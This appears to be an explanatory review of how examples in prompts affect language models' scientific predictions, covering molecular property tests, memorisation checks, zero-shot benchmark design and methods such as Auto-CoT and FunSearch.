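Correlation also does not capture one of the main benefits of examples, which is showing the scale of the values. Without examples, the models often predicted atomisation energies around 100 when the true values lay between −500 and −2,500. A chemist who needs actual values could benefit from sixty examples even if the correlation fell slightly.

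### Hiding the chemistry

The study repeated the test with 1,000 examples while hiding more and more of the chemistry, to separate prior knowledge from learning. The last two columns show the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model.

| Level | Name of the property in the prompt | Values | Molecules | Solubility | Lipophilicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its real name | original | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.72 |
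| 2 | a vague hint, such as "related to solubility" | transformed | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 3 | "molecular property" | original | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 4 | "molecular property" | transformed | SMILES | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 5 | "sample property" | original | disguised | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 6 | "sample property" | transformed | disguised | 0.92 | 0.35 |

The transformation reverses the sign of each value and rescales the range to 0–100. If the solubilities in a dataset ran from −10 to 0, naphthalene's −3.6 would become 36. The idea came from *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (Joe, Song and Chang, 2026), which found that models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly by a shortcut and did worse once a nonlinear formula had changed the values. To disguise the molecules, a program replaces every character of the SMILES string with another,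 so that benzene changes from c1ccccc1 to araaaaar. The new string still encodes the ring, but the model no longer recognises it as chemistry.

At level 1, the model can use remembered values, what it knows about the property, and the examples. Transforming the values makes remembered numbers harder to use. Removing the property's name leaves the model with general chemistry knowledge and the examples, and disguising the molecules leaves it with only patterns in unfamiliar strings. The levels do not separate these sources perfectly. Removing the name alone made no measurable difference across the nine models, probably because they could guess the property from the values.

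For lipophilicity, most of the accuracy depended on knowing some chemistry, and the fall from 0.72 to 0.35 is far larger than chance would explain. For solubility, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly the whole relation from the disguised examples. Judging by the study's own baseline, solubility seems easy to predict, though the study interprets such resilience as a sign of robust reasoning. The baseline counts how often each character occurs in a SMILES string (for naphthalene, ten c's, two 1s and two 2s) and fits a weight to each count by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. With 1,000 examples, it reached 0.89 for solubility, 0.40 for lipophilicity and 0.90 for atomisation energy. On fully disguised data, no language model clearly beat it.

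The models do more than count characters or rescale remembered numbers, though. In another test, the researchers passed the solubilities through a wave that rises and falls twice, so that knowing the true solubility barely helped predict the new value. On disguised molecules, the three largest models still reached correlations of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.49 from averaging the values of the most similar molecules.

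Hiding information sometimes raised the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on atomisation energy rose from 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6, which the study takes as evidence that wrong prior knowledge had interfered. However, nearly all of the gain had already appeared at level 4, where the values ran from 0 to 100 instead of into the negative thousands. The model may instead have had trouble with large negative numbers.

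### Remembered or predicted values

All three datasets had been public for years, so the models might have memorized the published values. To check, the study prompted the models for each value without examples and compared the digits with the published ones. Among predictions with the right first digit, it counted how many also had the right second digit, then did the same for the third. A model that had memorized the values would get nearly all of these digits right, while one that was estimating would match the next digit only about 10% of the time, because there are ten possible digits.

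The test included two sets of numbers that the models had almost certainly memorised, atomic weights and boiling points from Wikipedia. It also included antiviral potencies published in 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoff. The percentages combine all nine models.

| Values | All three digits right | Second digit right, if the first was | Third digit right, if the first two were |
|---|---|---|---|
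| Atomic weights | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Solubility | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomisation energy | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

The 17.8% for atomisation energy arises because the second digits of the true values cluster around a few numbers. Otherwise the three old datasets look just like the one the models could not have seen, so these nine models did not recite a large part of the published values. They may still have memorised approximate values, or learned which fragments of a molecule go with which values. The test also cannot show that the datasets were absent from the training data.

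The result does not carry over to newer models. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 12 datasets and found that, on five of the datasets, more than half of the models showed verbatim recall. The test flagged recall 89% more often at the higher of two reasoning levels. In "Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?", six of seven models recalled values from the solubility dataset. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37.2% of the values to three digits, and its typical error was 0.30 with 30 examples and 0.29 with 976, so the additional examples barely helped. Scores on that dataset are now a poor measure of how well a new model would predict an unpublished solubility.

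### Clinging to knowledge or giving it up

The explanation offered for the dip at sixty examples is incomplete. A model that kept its wrong assumptions and ignored the examples would do as badly as it does without them, but not worse. For it to do worse, the examples must interfere with useful prior knowledge.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of overreaction. The researchers had five models choose batches of experiments in seven simulated campaigns, for example to find a better catalyst, and showed them the results of each batch before they chose the next. They estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and from their choices. A rational learner's next change of mind should be unpredictable, because a learner that expected to become more optimistic would already have done so. But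 the models predictably tended to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones by more than the evidence justified. The largest shift came after the first batch.

On average, prior knowledge helped about as much as one batch of data, but the 95% interval ranged from slight harm to a benefit of 2.6 batches. In some cases it clearly misled the models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand in one dataset, and the name of a protein seemed to make GPT-5.4 favour a class of amino acids that did worse on average.

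Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, seem to have found the opposite. Shuffling the results shown to the models did not hurt their performance. In one search for genes that affect an immune signal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 of the 654 targets with real results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were not using the results. But a model that overreacted to real results could also score the same with shuffled ones. Akke and colleagues looked at the beliefs behind the models' choices, so their evidence for overreaction is more direct, although it concerns choosing experiments rather than predicting values.

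### Newer models with thirty examples

Busch and colleagues gave seven models from 2026 between 30 and 1,000 examples. Besides solubility, the models predicted lipophilicity and how strongly molecules block two enzymes, BACE-1 and the main protease of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19. For these three datasets, the researchers kept only test molecules absent from seven large public training collections. They compared the models with eight conventional methods, including TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from small tables of data. The table shows the difference in typical error (root mean square) between four of the language models and TabPFN with 30 examples. A negative number means that the language model was more accurate.

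| Model | Lipophilicity | BACE-1 | Coronavirus protease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.50 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.37 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.42 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.15 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

On lipophilicity, Sonnet 5.5 had a typical error of 0.60 (about a factor of 4) in one draw of 30 examples, compared with 1.17 (about a factor of 15) for TabPFN. With 1,000 examples, TabPFN's error fell by nearly half, to roughly what Sonnet 5.5 had achieved with 30. Sonnet 5.5's knowledge of lipophilicity was therefore worth several hundred measurements or more. Part of this may be approximate recall, because the data come from a public database and could be in the training data in another form.

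The advantage was much smaller for the two enzymes, for which the models had less prior knowledge, and it shrank as the number of examples grew. On all three datasets, every model did better with the largest number of examples than with 30. Busch and colleagues did not measure typical error without examples under the same prompt, so their study does not show whether 30 examples were better than none.

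Similar molecules make better examples than random ones. Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *MolReJev*, measured how often a model ranks an active molecule above an inactive one, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged over 16 groups of tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 49.0% without examples and 69.9% with the four most similar molecules. A version they trained on molecular data scored 91.9% on a set of protein-binding tasks with the four most similar examples and 66.2% with four random ones. Another model, without chemical training, did best on average with two examples and worse with four or eight. These gains depend on finding, for each new molecule, a similar one that has already been measured, which is easier among thousands of measurements than among sixty.

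### A chemist with 60 measurements

Sixty examples did worse than none in tests of older models, but the prompts differed in several ways and the comparison did not account for errors of scale. The result is therefore not a good reason to leave the examples out. All sixty fit easily into a prompt, so there is no need to select among them. Asking the model to average the values of similar molecules is risky if it can already predict the property well. Rescaling very large or negative values may help.

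A language model's advantage depends mainly on how much it already knows about the property. For a well-studied property such as lipophilicity, a strong current model given sixty examples will probably beat conventional methods trained on the same data. For a new assay, its lead may be small or absent, and a conventional method needs far less computing. TabPFN, for example, took 9 to 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 30 molecules.

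The chemist can check this by splitting the sixty molecules into five groups of twelve and predicting each group from the other 48. The methods to compare are the language model with the 48 examples, the same model without them, and a conventional method such as TabPFN or ridge regression. Sixty molecules are enough to detect a gap as large as the one for lipophilicity, but probably too few to detect one like Sonnet 5.5's lead of 0.10 on the coronavirus protease. The 95% interval for that lead ran from 0.03 to 0.18 with 150 test molecules, and with 60 it would be about 1.6 times as wide and would include zero.

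If the language model predicts best, its uncertainty estimates can help a little in choosing what to measure next. In the tests by Busch and colleagues, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, about as good as for conventional methods. The estimates are too rough to replace an important measurement.

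## Why examples may be missing in new research

The chemist with sixty measured molecules can put all of them in a prompt. A researcher with a new question may have nothing to put there, and this is the main scientific argument for zero-shot testing. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test should give a model the information it will have in use.
2. In discovery, solved instances of the target problem are often unavailable.
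3. Tests of a model's value for discovery should therefore often be zero-shot.

A solved instance is a case of the same problem with a known answer. If the problem is predicting which compounds block a new protein, a solved instance is a compound that a laboratory has already tested on that protein.

### Matching the test to its use

Some recent benchmarks are designed to give systems the same information a discoverer would have. In *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a system must form and test scientific claims from a fixed dataset, without the original study's conclusions or the standard way of analysing the data. *SFBench* (2026) describes attaching a date to each problem and allowing only information from before that date.

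A model's answers depend on its training data as well as its prompt. *TruthInsightBench* keeps the original conclusions out of the system's workspace, but its protocol cannot rule out that the papers were in the model's training data. Even with a zero-shot prompt, a model may therefore have information that the researchers lacked when they made the discovery.

A test that matches its use will sometimes include examples. A laboratory with forty measured solubilities should test a model with those forty in the prompt. Testers may also have reasons to ignore the conditions of use. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models analyse measurements from solid-state physics, puts three solved cases before almost every question so that scores would depend on the model and not on the tester's skill at writing prompts. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional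 traces across the social sciences* (2026) tests how well models judge research ideas. The researchers left examples out because a paper's success also reflects its writing, its execution and its luck with reviewers, and they wanted to test judgements of the idea alone. Such choices make sense for comparing models but are harder to defend when the aim is to predict how useful a model will be in a particular laboratory.

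### Problems without a known answer

Examples may be missing because nobody has solved any instance of a problem. This can happen in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. For any of those diseases, no one can show a model a drug that works. In mathematics, one problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI released the problem.

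In other cases, examples are missing because no one has made the measurements yet. When a laboratory sets up a new test of biological activity, it has a description of the test and a collection of molecules, but no results. *BioassayCLR*, a model built for this situation, compares the test's description with the structure of each molecule, and can make predictions before any compound is known to be active or inactive. *Zero-shot Learning for Preclinical Drug Screening* (2024) describes the same difficulty with new compounds, whose effects on cells are often unknown. Learning a task from its description predates chat models. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, applied the idea to recognising characters and to ranking compounds in drug discovery.

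This kind of shortage can end quickly, because the first plate of compounds the laboratory tests provides examples. A zero-shot test therefore represents only the first round of the work.

### Cost, length and secrecy

Experts' time is expensive. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing the few hundred problems of the original FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI says paying mathematicians is its main cost for FrontierMath's open problems too. *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of quantum science questions, does not measure human performance because the researchers could not recruit experts in every subfield.

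The cost of writing test questions is only weak evidence that testers leave out examples because of expense. A tester who has paid for two hundred questions with answers can usually afford five more as demonstrations. Examples can also be made more cheaply. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) had GPT-4o draft worked examples and people check them, then used the same lists of up to 12 examples for every model and method. The effort matters more to users, since a scientist with one question will rarely spend a day writing worked examples for it.

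Examples can also be too long for the prompt. Wong and colleagues tested models on simulated spectra, which show how many electrons leave a material at each energy and momentum. At the standard resolution, a spectrum is a grid of 100 by 100 numbers. The solved example spectra used around 100,000 tokens, and doubling the resolution in both directions would increase that to about 400,000. The researchers therefore could not separate the effect of adding examples from that of a longer prompt or a coarser grid.

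The researchers got around the problem by supplying the spectra as files and letting the models write and run code. The best score then rose from 0.34 to 0.46, where 1 is a perfect answer. Code that a graduate student wrote in three days scored 0.45. In one version of the test, the models checked their code by running it on the solved spectra and comparing the results with the known answers, so these examples did not have to fit in the prompt.

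Research that takes weeks is harder to show in a worked example. Epoch AI gives a model up to a million tokens of output per attempt on its open mathematics problems (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A finished solution might fit in a prompt, but an example that included the false starts would be as long as the attempt itself.

Other examples exist but have to stay private. A drug company may not want to send unpublished measurements to an outside model, and a biosecurity tester should not publish a solved protocol for making a virus more dangerous. Secrecy affects the argument differently from the other reasons because the company's own chemists have the measurements and can run an open-weight model on their own computers. A public zero-shot test would leave out information those chemists have, so the argument's first premise would not hold for them.

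### Examples that mislead or give the answer away

The available examples may come from a different population than the question. Huang and colleagues showed how much this matters in drug repurposing with TxGNN, a neural network that works on a graph of medical facts rather than written prompts. They use "zero-shot" to mean that the training data contain no drugs for the disease in question.

In the TxGNN study, researchers first hid a random selection of drug–disease pairs, so most of the test diseases still had other known drugs. Three of the eight earlier methods scored above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best scored 0.873. The researchers then hid every drug for a random set of diseases. The earlier methods often did much worse, and TxGNN beat the next best by 19%. The researchers cite the explanation that earlier methods mainly look for drugs similar to those already used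 for a disease, which is impossible when there are none. A language model could also rely too much on similarity to existing drugs if all its demonstrations came from well-studied diseases.

An example can also make the question too easy. SSRI drugs treat several psychiatric conditions, so a model that has just seen one listed as a treatment for depression can easily suggest it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test of their model, TxGNN, that hid the drugs for a whole group of related diseases and some other facts about those diseases. In this test, TxGNN's lead over the best earlier method for predicting treatments ranged from 0.5% to 59.3% across nine groups.

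The stricter test departs from the first premise, because a psychiatrist looking for a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder knows that SSRIs treat depression. The test suits diseases with no related disease that can be treated, but for others it withholds information that a real user would have.

Wong and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of the problem. In early trials, models sometimes copied an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new spectrum, so the researchers made sure that no example had the same answer as the question. Copying then could not earn points.

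### The argument in single-cell biology

Biologists measure the gene activity of individual cells, often to find out what types of cell a tissue contains. They can fine-tune a model to recognise cell types only if they already have cells of known type. In exploratory work they often don't, so the model has to be useful without further training. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* that researchers should therefore test it that way.

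The researchers tested Geneformer, trained on about 27 million human cells, and scGPT, trained on up to 33 million. Neither is a chat model. The tests were "zero-shot" in the single-cell sense, meaning that the researchers used each model's representation of a cell without training the model further. Both models' developers had reported strong results after fine-tuning.

The test used five datasets with known cell types, which the researchers needed only for scoring. They compared the two models with Harmony and scVI, two simpler, established programs for combining single-cell data, and with a third simple method that keeps only the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most between cells. Overall, both models separated the cell types worse than all three methods. scGPT beat all three on only one dataset, which had 12,000 blood cells.

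Geneformer and scGPT also had trouble with batch effects, differences between cells caused by the experiment rather than biology. Geneformer grouped pancreas cells mainly by the experiment they came from. Across all the datasets, batch accounted for a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's output than in the original measurements.

The researchers then checked how well the models could predict the activity of hidden genes, the task they were trained on. In its basic mode, scGPT did worse than a rule that always predicts the average.

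The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that Kedzierska and colleagues trained scVI and Harmony on each test dataset, including information about which batch each cell came from, which gave those methods an advantage. They argue that this is reasonable because laboratories can often train a small model on their own data when they cannot fine-tune a large one. The second is that scGPT had seen two of the five datasets in training, and Geneformer had seen part of a third. This should have helped them, but neither did consistently better on data it had already seen.

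The reasoning about missing labels also applies to chat models, but the results do not, because a chat model can read instructions and may have learned about cell types from textbooks. The alternative to a zero-shot test is also different, since a chat model can use a few examples in its prompt without fine-tuning.

### Scientists learn from solved problems

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn considered solved problems central to science, which suggests an objection to the second premise. In his 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he called them exemplars, "the concrete problem-solutions that students encounter from the start of their scientific education". Training with exemplars lets scientists see new puzzles in terms of familiar ones, according to the section *The Concept of a Paradigm* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*. A scientist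 facing a new problem almost always has related cases to draw on, so a prompt without examples may be less realistic than one with a few.

Related cases exist for most of the problems above. A new drug target may have few measurements, but it often belongs to a family of proteins with many more. Erhan, L'Heureux and colleagues used such family data to improve predictions in *Collaborative Filtering on a Family of Biological Targets*. TxGNN uses information from similar diseases. Even the open mathematics problems have easier variants with known solutions. When Epoch AI released its pilot set, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve these variants but made little progress on the open problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system has since solved one of the open problems, a conjecture from 2019.

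The objection is correct that the second premise covers only solved instances of the target problem. A lack of solved instances does not justify withholding related cases that a user would have.

But someone has to choose the related cases, and for a new problem that choice can be much of the work. Kuhn argued that no set of rules can capture the perception that one puzzle resembles another. A tester who picks a helpful example has already made the connection, so the score no longer measures whether the model could have made it. A zero-shot prompt leaves that step to the model, which has read many exemplars in training. Epoch AI observed in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. Those systems had evidently found suitable techniques for new problems, which is close to what Kuhn described.

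### Adapting to a few results

Another objection is that discovery requires a model to learn from new results, which only a test with examples can measure. The best evidence for this objection is a small experiment in *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), which trained models on 10,000 arithmetic problems using the digits 1 to 9, such as 4+9−8+8=13, then tested them on problems that involve zero, such as 3−3=0. During training, the models saw the symbol 0 only as the last digit of answers such as 10.

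The main models had 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2. The researchers first trained some of them on English text with numerals and mathematical symbols removed. None learned to handle zero, with or without this English training. Two open models with a billion parameters also failed.

The researchers then added between 1 and 1,024 problems involving zero to the training data. With 64, the model that had learned English first solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. The model that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Without any examples, both models had failed the test, so it had shown no difference between them.

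These examples were training data that changed the models' weights, so the experiment does not directly test demonstrations in a prompt. The models were also tiny by current standards. The English text still contained numbers written as words, so the models trained on it may have been exposed to the word "zero". Zeng and colleagues call zero a special case, but nine was also among the hardest digits to leave out of training. When they repeated the test in base 8, seven was among the hardest instead.

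The experiment shows that a zero-shot score can miss a real difference in how fast models learn. But whoever first thought of zero had no examples of it, and the zero-shot test correctly showed that none of these models could do the same.

Real research combines zero-shot and few-shot conditions, because examples accumulate as the work goes on. In one part of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), models propose hypotheses, receive feedback from simulations or experiments, and revise their ideas. A test like this can start with no examples and still measure adaptation. It also measures whether the model chooses informative experiments, which a fixed few-shot prompt does not. Testing the whole sequence is worthwhile because models can misjudge early evidence, as in the simulated campaigns of Akke and colleagues, where they overreacted to their first batch of results.

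### Hypotheses with and without examples

Examples might also narrow a model's ideas. In *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models the background of each of 200 biomedical papers and asked for a hypothesis. The papers were published in August 2023, after the models' training data ended. The prompts contained no examples, five random examples from earlier papers, or five examples whose background resembled the one given. ChatGPT rated each hypothesis from 0 to 3 for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability (whether existing methods could test it).

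Qi and colleagues report that random examples weakened the two largest models, Llama-2-70b-chat and WizardLM-70B. Their tables support this only for word overlap between the model's hypothesis and the published one. On a standard overlap score, Llama fell from 11.4 to 7.6 and WizardLM from 14.3 to 13.8. Average ratings rose for both models, from 2.04 to 2.20 for Llama and from 1.91 to 2.01 for WizardLM. Three human raters with a biomedical background also preferred the hypotheses written with random examples.

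Across the six general-purpose models in the study, the ratings averaged as follows:

| Rating by ChatGPT (0 to 3) | No examples | Five random examples | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Verifiability | 1.94 | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Average of all four ratings | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The examples made the hypotheses easier to test but less novel, and the overall average hardly changed. Similar examples reduced novelty more than random ones did. A later version of the study, *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (2024), describes the result as a trade-off between novelty and verifiability. That description fits the data better than the claim that zero-shot prompts are superior.

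The loss of novelty matters for discovery, but a high novelty rating is not evidence that a hypothesis is true. All of these models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different now.

### Scores that understate a model

A zero-shot test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 34 test sets on which a model called Jev, given no examples, did worse than specialised methods. One of the four causes it identifies is that the question left out a labelling convention. Suppose a test asks whether a medical note reports a side effect, and the labellers had agreed to ignore mild headaches. A model that isn't told this will lose points even if it interprets the notes correctly. In some cases, adding the convention to the question restored the model's accuracy. A language model drafted the list of causes, and the researcher who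 checked it changed the main cause for 7 of the 34 test sets, so the classification involves some judgement.

A tester can often state a convention in the instructions instead of showing it through examples. This is harder in new research, where a scientist may follow a convention without noticing it. Examples can convey such a convention even if nobody has written it down.

Even with examples, models may miss facts in scientific texts. *Zero-Shot Open-Schema Entity Structure Discovery* (2025) tested how completely models could extract facts from texts on batteries, economics and politics. Examples generally helped, but they improved completeness less for battery science. The proposed reason is that the missing facts were in descriptions of complicated experimental conditions.

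Zero-shot scores do not always fall short. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compared five language models without examples to a version of TabPFN with 16 labelled examples, on 32 tables of data. Eight of the tables came out after October 2024, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. All but the smallest language model did about as well as TabPFN. Because the comparison is between different models, it does not show whether the language models would have done better with the 16 examples.

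If a few solved cases exist, a tester can run the same questions with and without them to measure how much the zero-shot score understates the model's ability. Without any solved cases, nobody can measure this directly, and the tester can only improve the rest of the prompt.

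## What can take the place of examples

A tester who has no solved cases of a problem can put other material in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a precise description of the task can be worth many examples, and an expert can add background knowledge. Researchers have also tried solved cases of other tasks, examples that the model writes itself, and questions without answers. Some search systems score their own attempts and return the best ones to the prompt as examples.

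### Examples borrowed from another task

Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, tested whether one solved example from a different task helps a model. Ten source tasks supplied the examples. Five target tasks stood in for new ones, although all were public datasets. They included science exam questions, medical exam questions and judging the tone of financial news. The researchers built each prompt in three steps:

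1. An encoder finds the source question closest in meaning to the target question.
2. The prompt opens with a description of the source task, followed by that question and its answer.
3. A description of the target task comes next, followed by the target question.

The table gives the average accuracy over the five targets.

| Model | No examples | One borrowed example (average over ten source tasks) |
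|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 18.4% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8% | 72.0% |

The smallest model doubled its score, largely because the borrowed example showed it how to format its answers. Without an example, it scored 4.2% on the four-option medical questions, where guessing earns 25%, so most of its replies were probably not valid letters. With a borrowed example, it averaged 27.3%, hardly better than guessing. On science exam questions, an example from a common-sense quiz raised its score from 8.0% to 65.6%, because the model could already answer many of them and needed only the format.

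All of GPT-3.5's gain came from the financial news task, where its average rose from 57.5% to 73.4%. On the other four target tasks, borrowed examples lowered its average from 72.9% to 71.7%.

An example borrowed from another task can also mislead the model. When the source task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, models sometimes answered the financial question with a string of such labels. Models did much worse with random source questions than with similar ones, and adding more borrowed examples did not help.

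The best source task differs between targets, and finding it by comparing scores takes labelled target questions, which a researcher with a new problem does not have. Chatterjee and colleagues found that in 80% of cases, the best source was the one whose description produced internal activity in the model most similar to that produced by the target's description. This comparison needs no labels. They warn that the method may fail on a task unlike any available source, and that it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

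### Examples the model writes for itself

In analogical prompting, the model makes up its own examples before it answers. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The prompt contains the problem and an instruction to recall three related but distinct problems, solve them, and then solve the original one. In one case, an airline has three steak and three fish meals for six crew members, and the model must find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag without putting them back. It solved those, then solved the pilot problem the same way: 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

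On competition mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% when it generated its own worked examples, compared with 33.9% when told to think step by step and 34.9% with five worked examples from the dataset. The method suits stronger models. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 scored 61% with its own examples and 57% with similar ones retrieved from the training set, while the weaker text-davinci-001 scored 9% and 11%.

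Examples that a model writes for itself may help for reasons other than analogy. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to write random examples rather than relevant ones, including biology questions such as how photosynthesis works. On the GSM8K math problems, the model scored 75.3% after the biology examples and 71.5% after relevant ones. On five other reasoning tasks, it scored slightly higher with relevant examples, 63.2% compared with 61.7%.

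Qin and colleagues traced the mathematics result to mistakes in the examples. They checked 50 model-written problems of each type and found correct solutions for 62% of the relevant problems and 86% of the random mathematics problems. The relevant problems were harder, so the model got more of them wrong. When GPT-4 supplied the answers, the score on competition mathematics rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples, and reached 40.0% with random mathematics examples. Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters most, but these figures suggest that relevance also helps when the answers are correct.

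This is a serious limitation for new research. A model that cannot solve a problem will often fail on closely related problems too, so the most relevant examples it writes are the most likely to be wrong, and the researcher may have no way to check them.

### Questions without answers

A researcher with a new problem often has plenty of unsolved cases, such as a list of molecules that nobody has measured. Listing problems without solutions in the prompt helped in mathematics, but the base models that Min and colleagues tested gained nothing from questions alone. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that questions alone might help even with an unfamiliar task, if the model's training leaves few plausible rules to choose from.

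The model can also answer the questions first and use its own answers as examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, developed a method called Auto-CoT that does this:

1. A program uses an encoder to sort the unsolved questions into groups of similar ones, typically eight.
2. In each group, the program starts with the question nearest the centre.
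3. The model answers it after the phrase "Let's think step by step". If the question is longer than 60 tokens or the reasoning takes more than five steps, the program moves on to the next question in the group.
4. The chosen questions, with the model's own reasoning and answers, become the demonstrations.

On MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored 78.7% with only the phrase "Let's think step by step", 92.0% with examples generated by Auto-CoT, and 91.7% with examples written by people.

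Taking one question from each group matters because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions. GPT-3 misread two problems about how long a chef needs to cook "the rest" of some potatoes, giving the total time instead. With those two answers as examples, it made the same mistake on a third potato problem, answering 135 minutes instead of 63. With random examples, it answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the 128 MultiArith questions GPT-3 had got wrong without examples, it still failed on 46.9% when the examples were similar questions and 25.8% when they were random.

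Other methods filter the model's answers. *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases*, a survey from 2025, describes one that prefers answers the model gives consistently and another that stores only confident answers. Neither would filter out the potato mistake if the model made it every time.

Chatterjee and colleagues had the model answer eight target questions using examples borrowed from all ten source tasks, and kept the majority answer to each. With these eight questions and answers as examples, the smaller LLaMA-2 averaged 48.5%, compared with 47.6% when the examples had the true answers. It averaged only 26.9% when it had produced the eight answers without borrowed examples.

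A model can even use text from outside the task's own data. Lyu and colleagues searched a large text collection for sentences similar to the test sentence and gave them random labels. To keep the model from simply copying the labels, they used the sentence next to each match instead of the match itself, and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". With 16 of these pseudo-demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 65.8% on six datasets, compared with 61.0% with no examples and 67.9% with 16 real ones. Without the two precautions, it scored 58.5%, worse than with no examples.

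### One round of FunSearch

All of these methods rely on what the model already knows, and nothing outside the model checks that its examples are right. Search systems add a program that scores each attempt. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used such scores to make new mathematical discoveries.

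One of the problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.

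The researchers gave FunSearch a scoring program and a simple procedure for building a cap set. The procedure adds one point at a time, always taking the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. The language model's job was to write the function that sets the priorities. The starting function gave every point the same priority. Each round then goes as follows:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from its database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
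2. It puts them in the prompt in order of score, naming the worse one "priority_v0" and the better one "priority_v1". The prompt ends with the first line of an empty function called "priority_v2".
3. The language model writes the body of the new function.
4. The scoring program runs the building procedure with that function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
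5. FunSearch stores the new function with its score, ready for a later prompt.

The names prompt the model to continue a series in which each version improves on the last. Using two earlier functions worked better than using one, and using more than two helped little more. FunSearch divides its database into separate groups of functions to keep the search from settling on one idea. Every four hours, it empties the weaker half of the groups and restarts each of them with the best function from a surviving group.

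FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It used a language model with no further training for the problem, and the paper's results required generating about a million programs. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. If that rate is typical, someone repeating the experiment would need about 24 runs for an even chance of reaching it.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

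Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code instead of a single function. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the evolving code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs generated | millions | thousands |
| Time to score one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | can be hours, on many processors |
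| Material in the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, background and detailed feedback |

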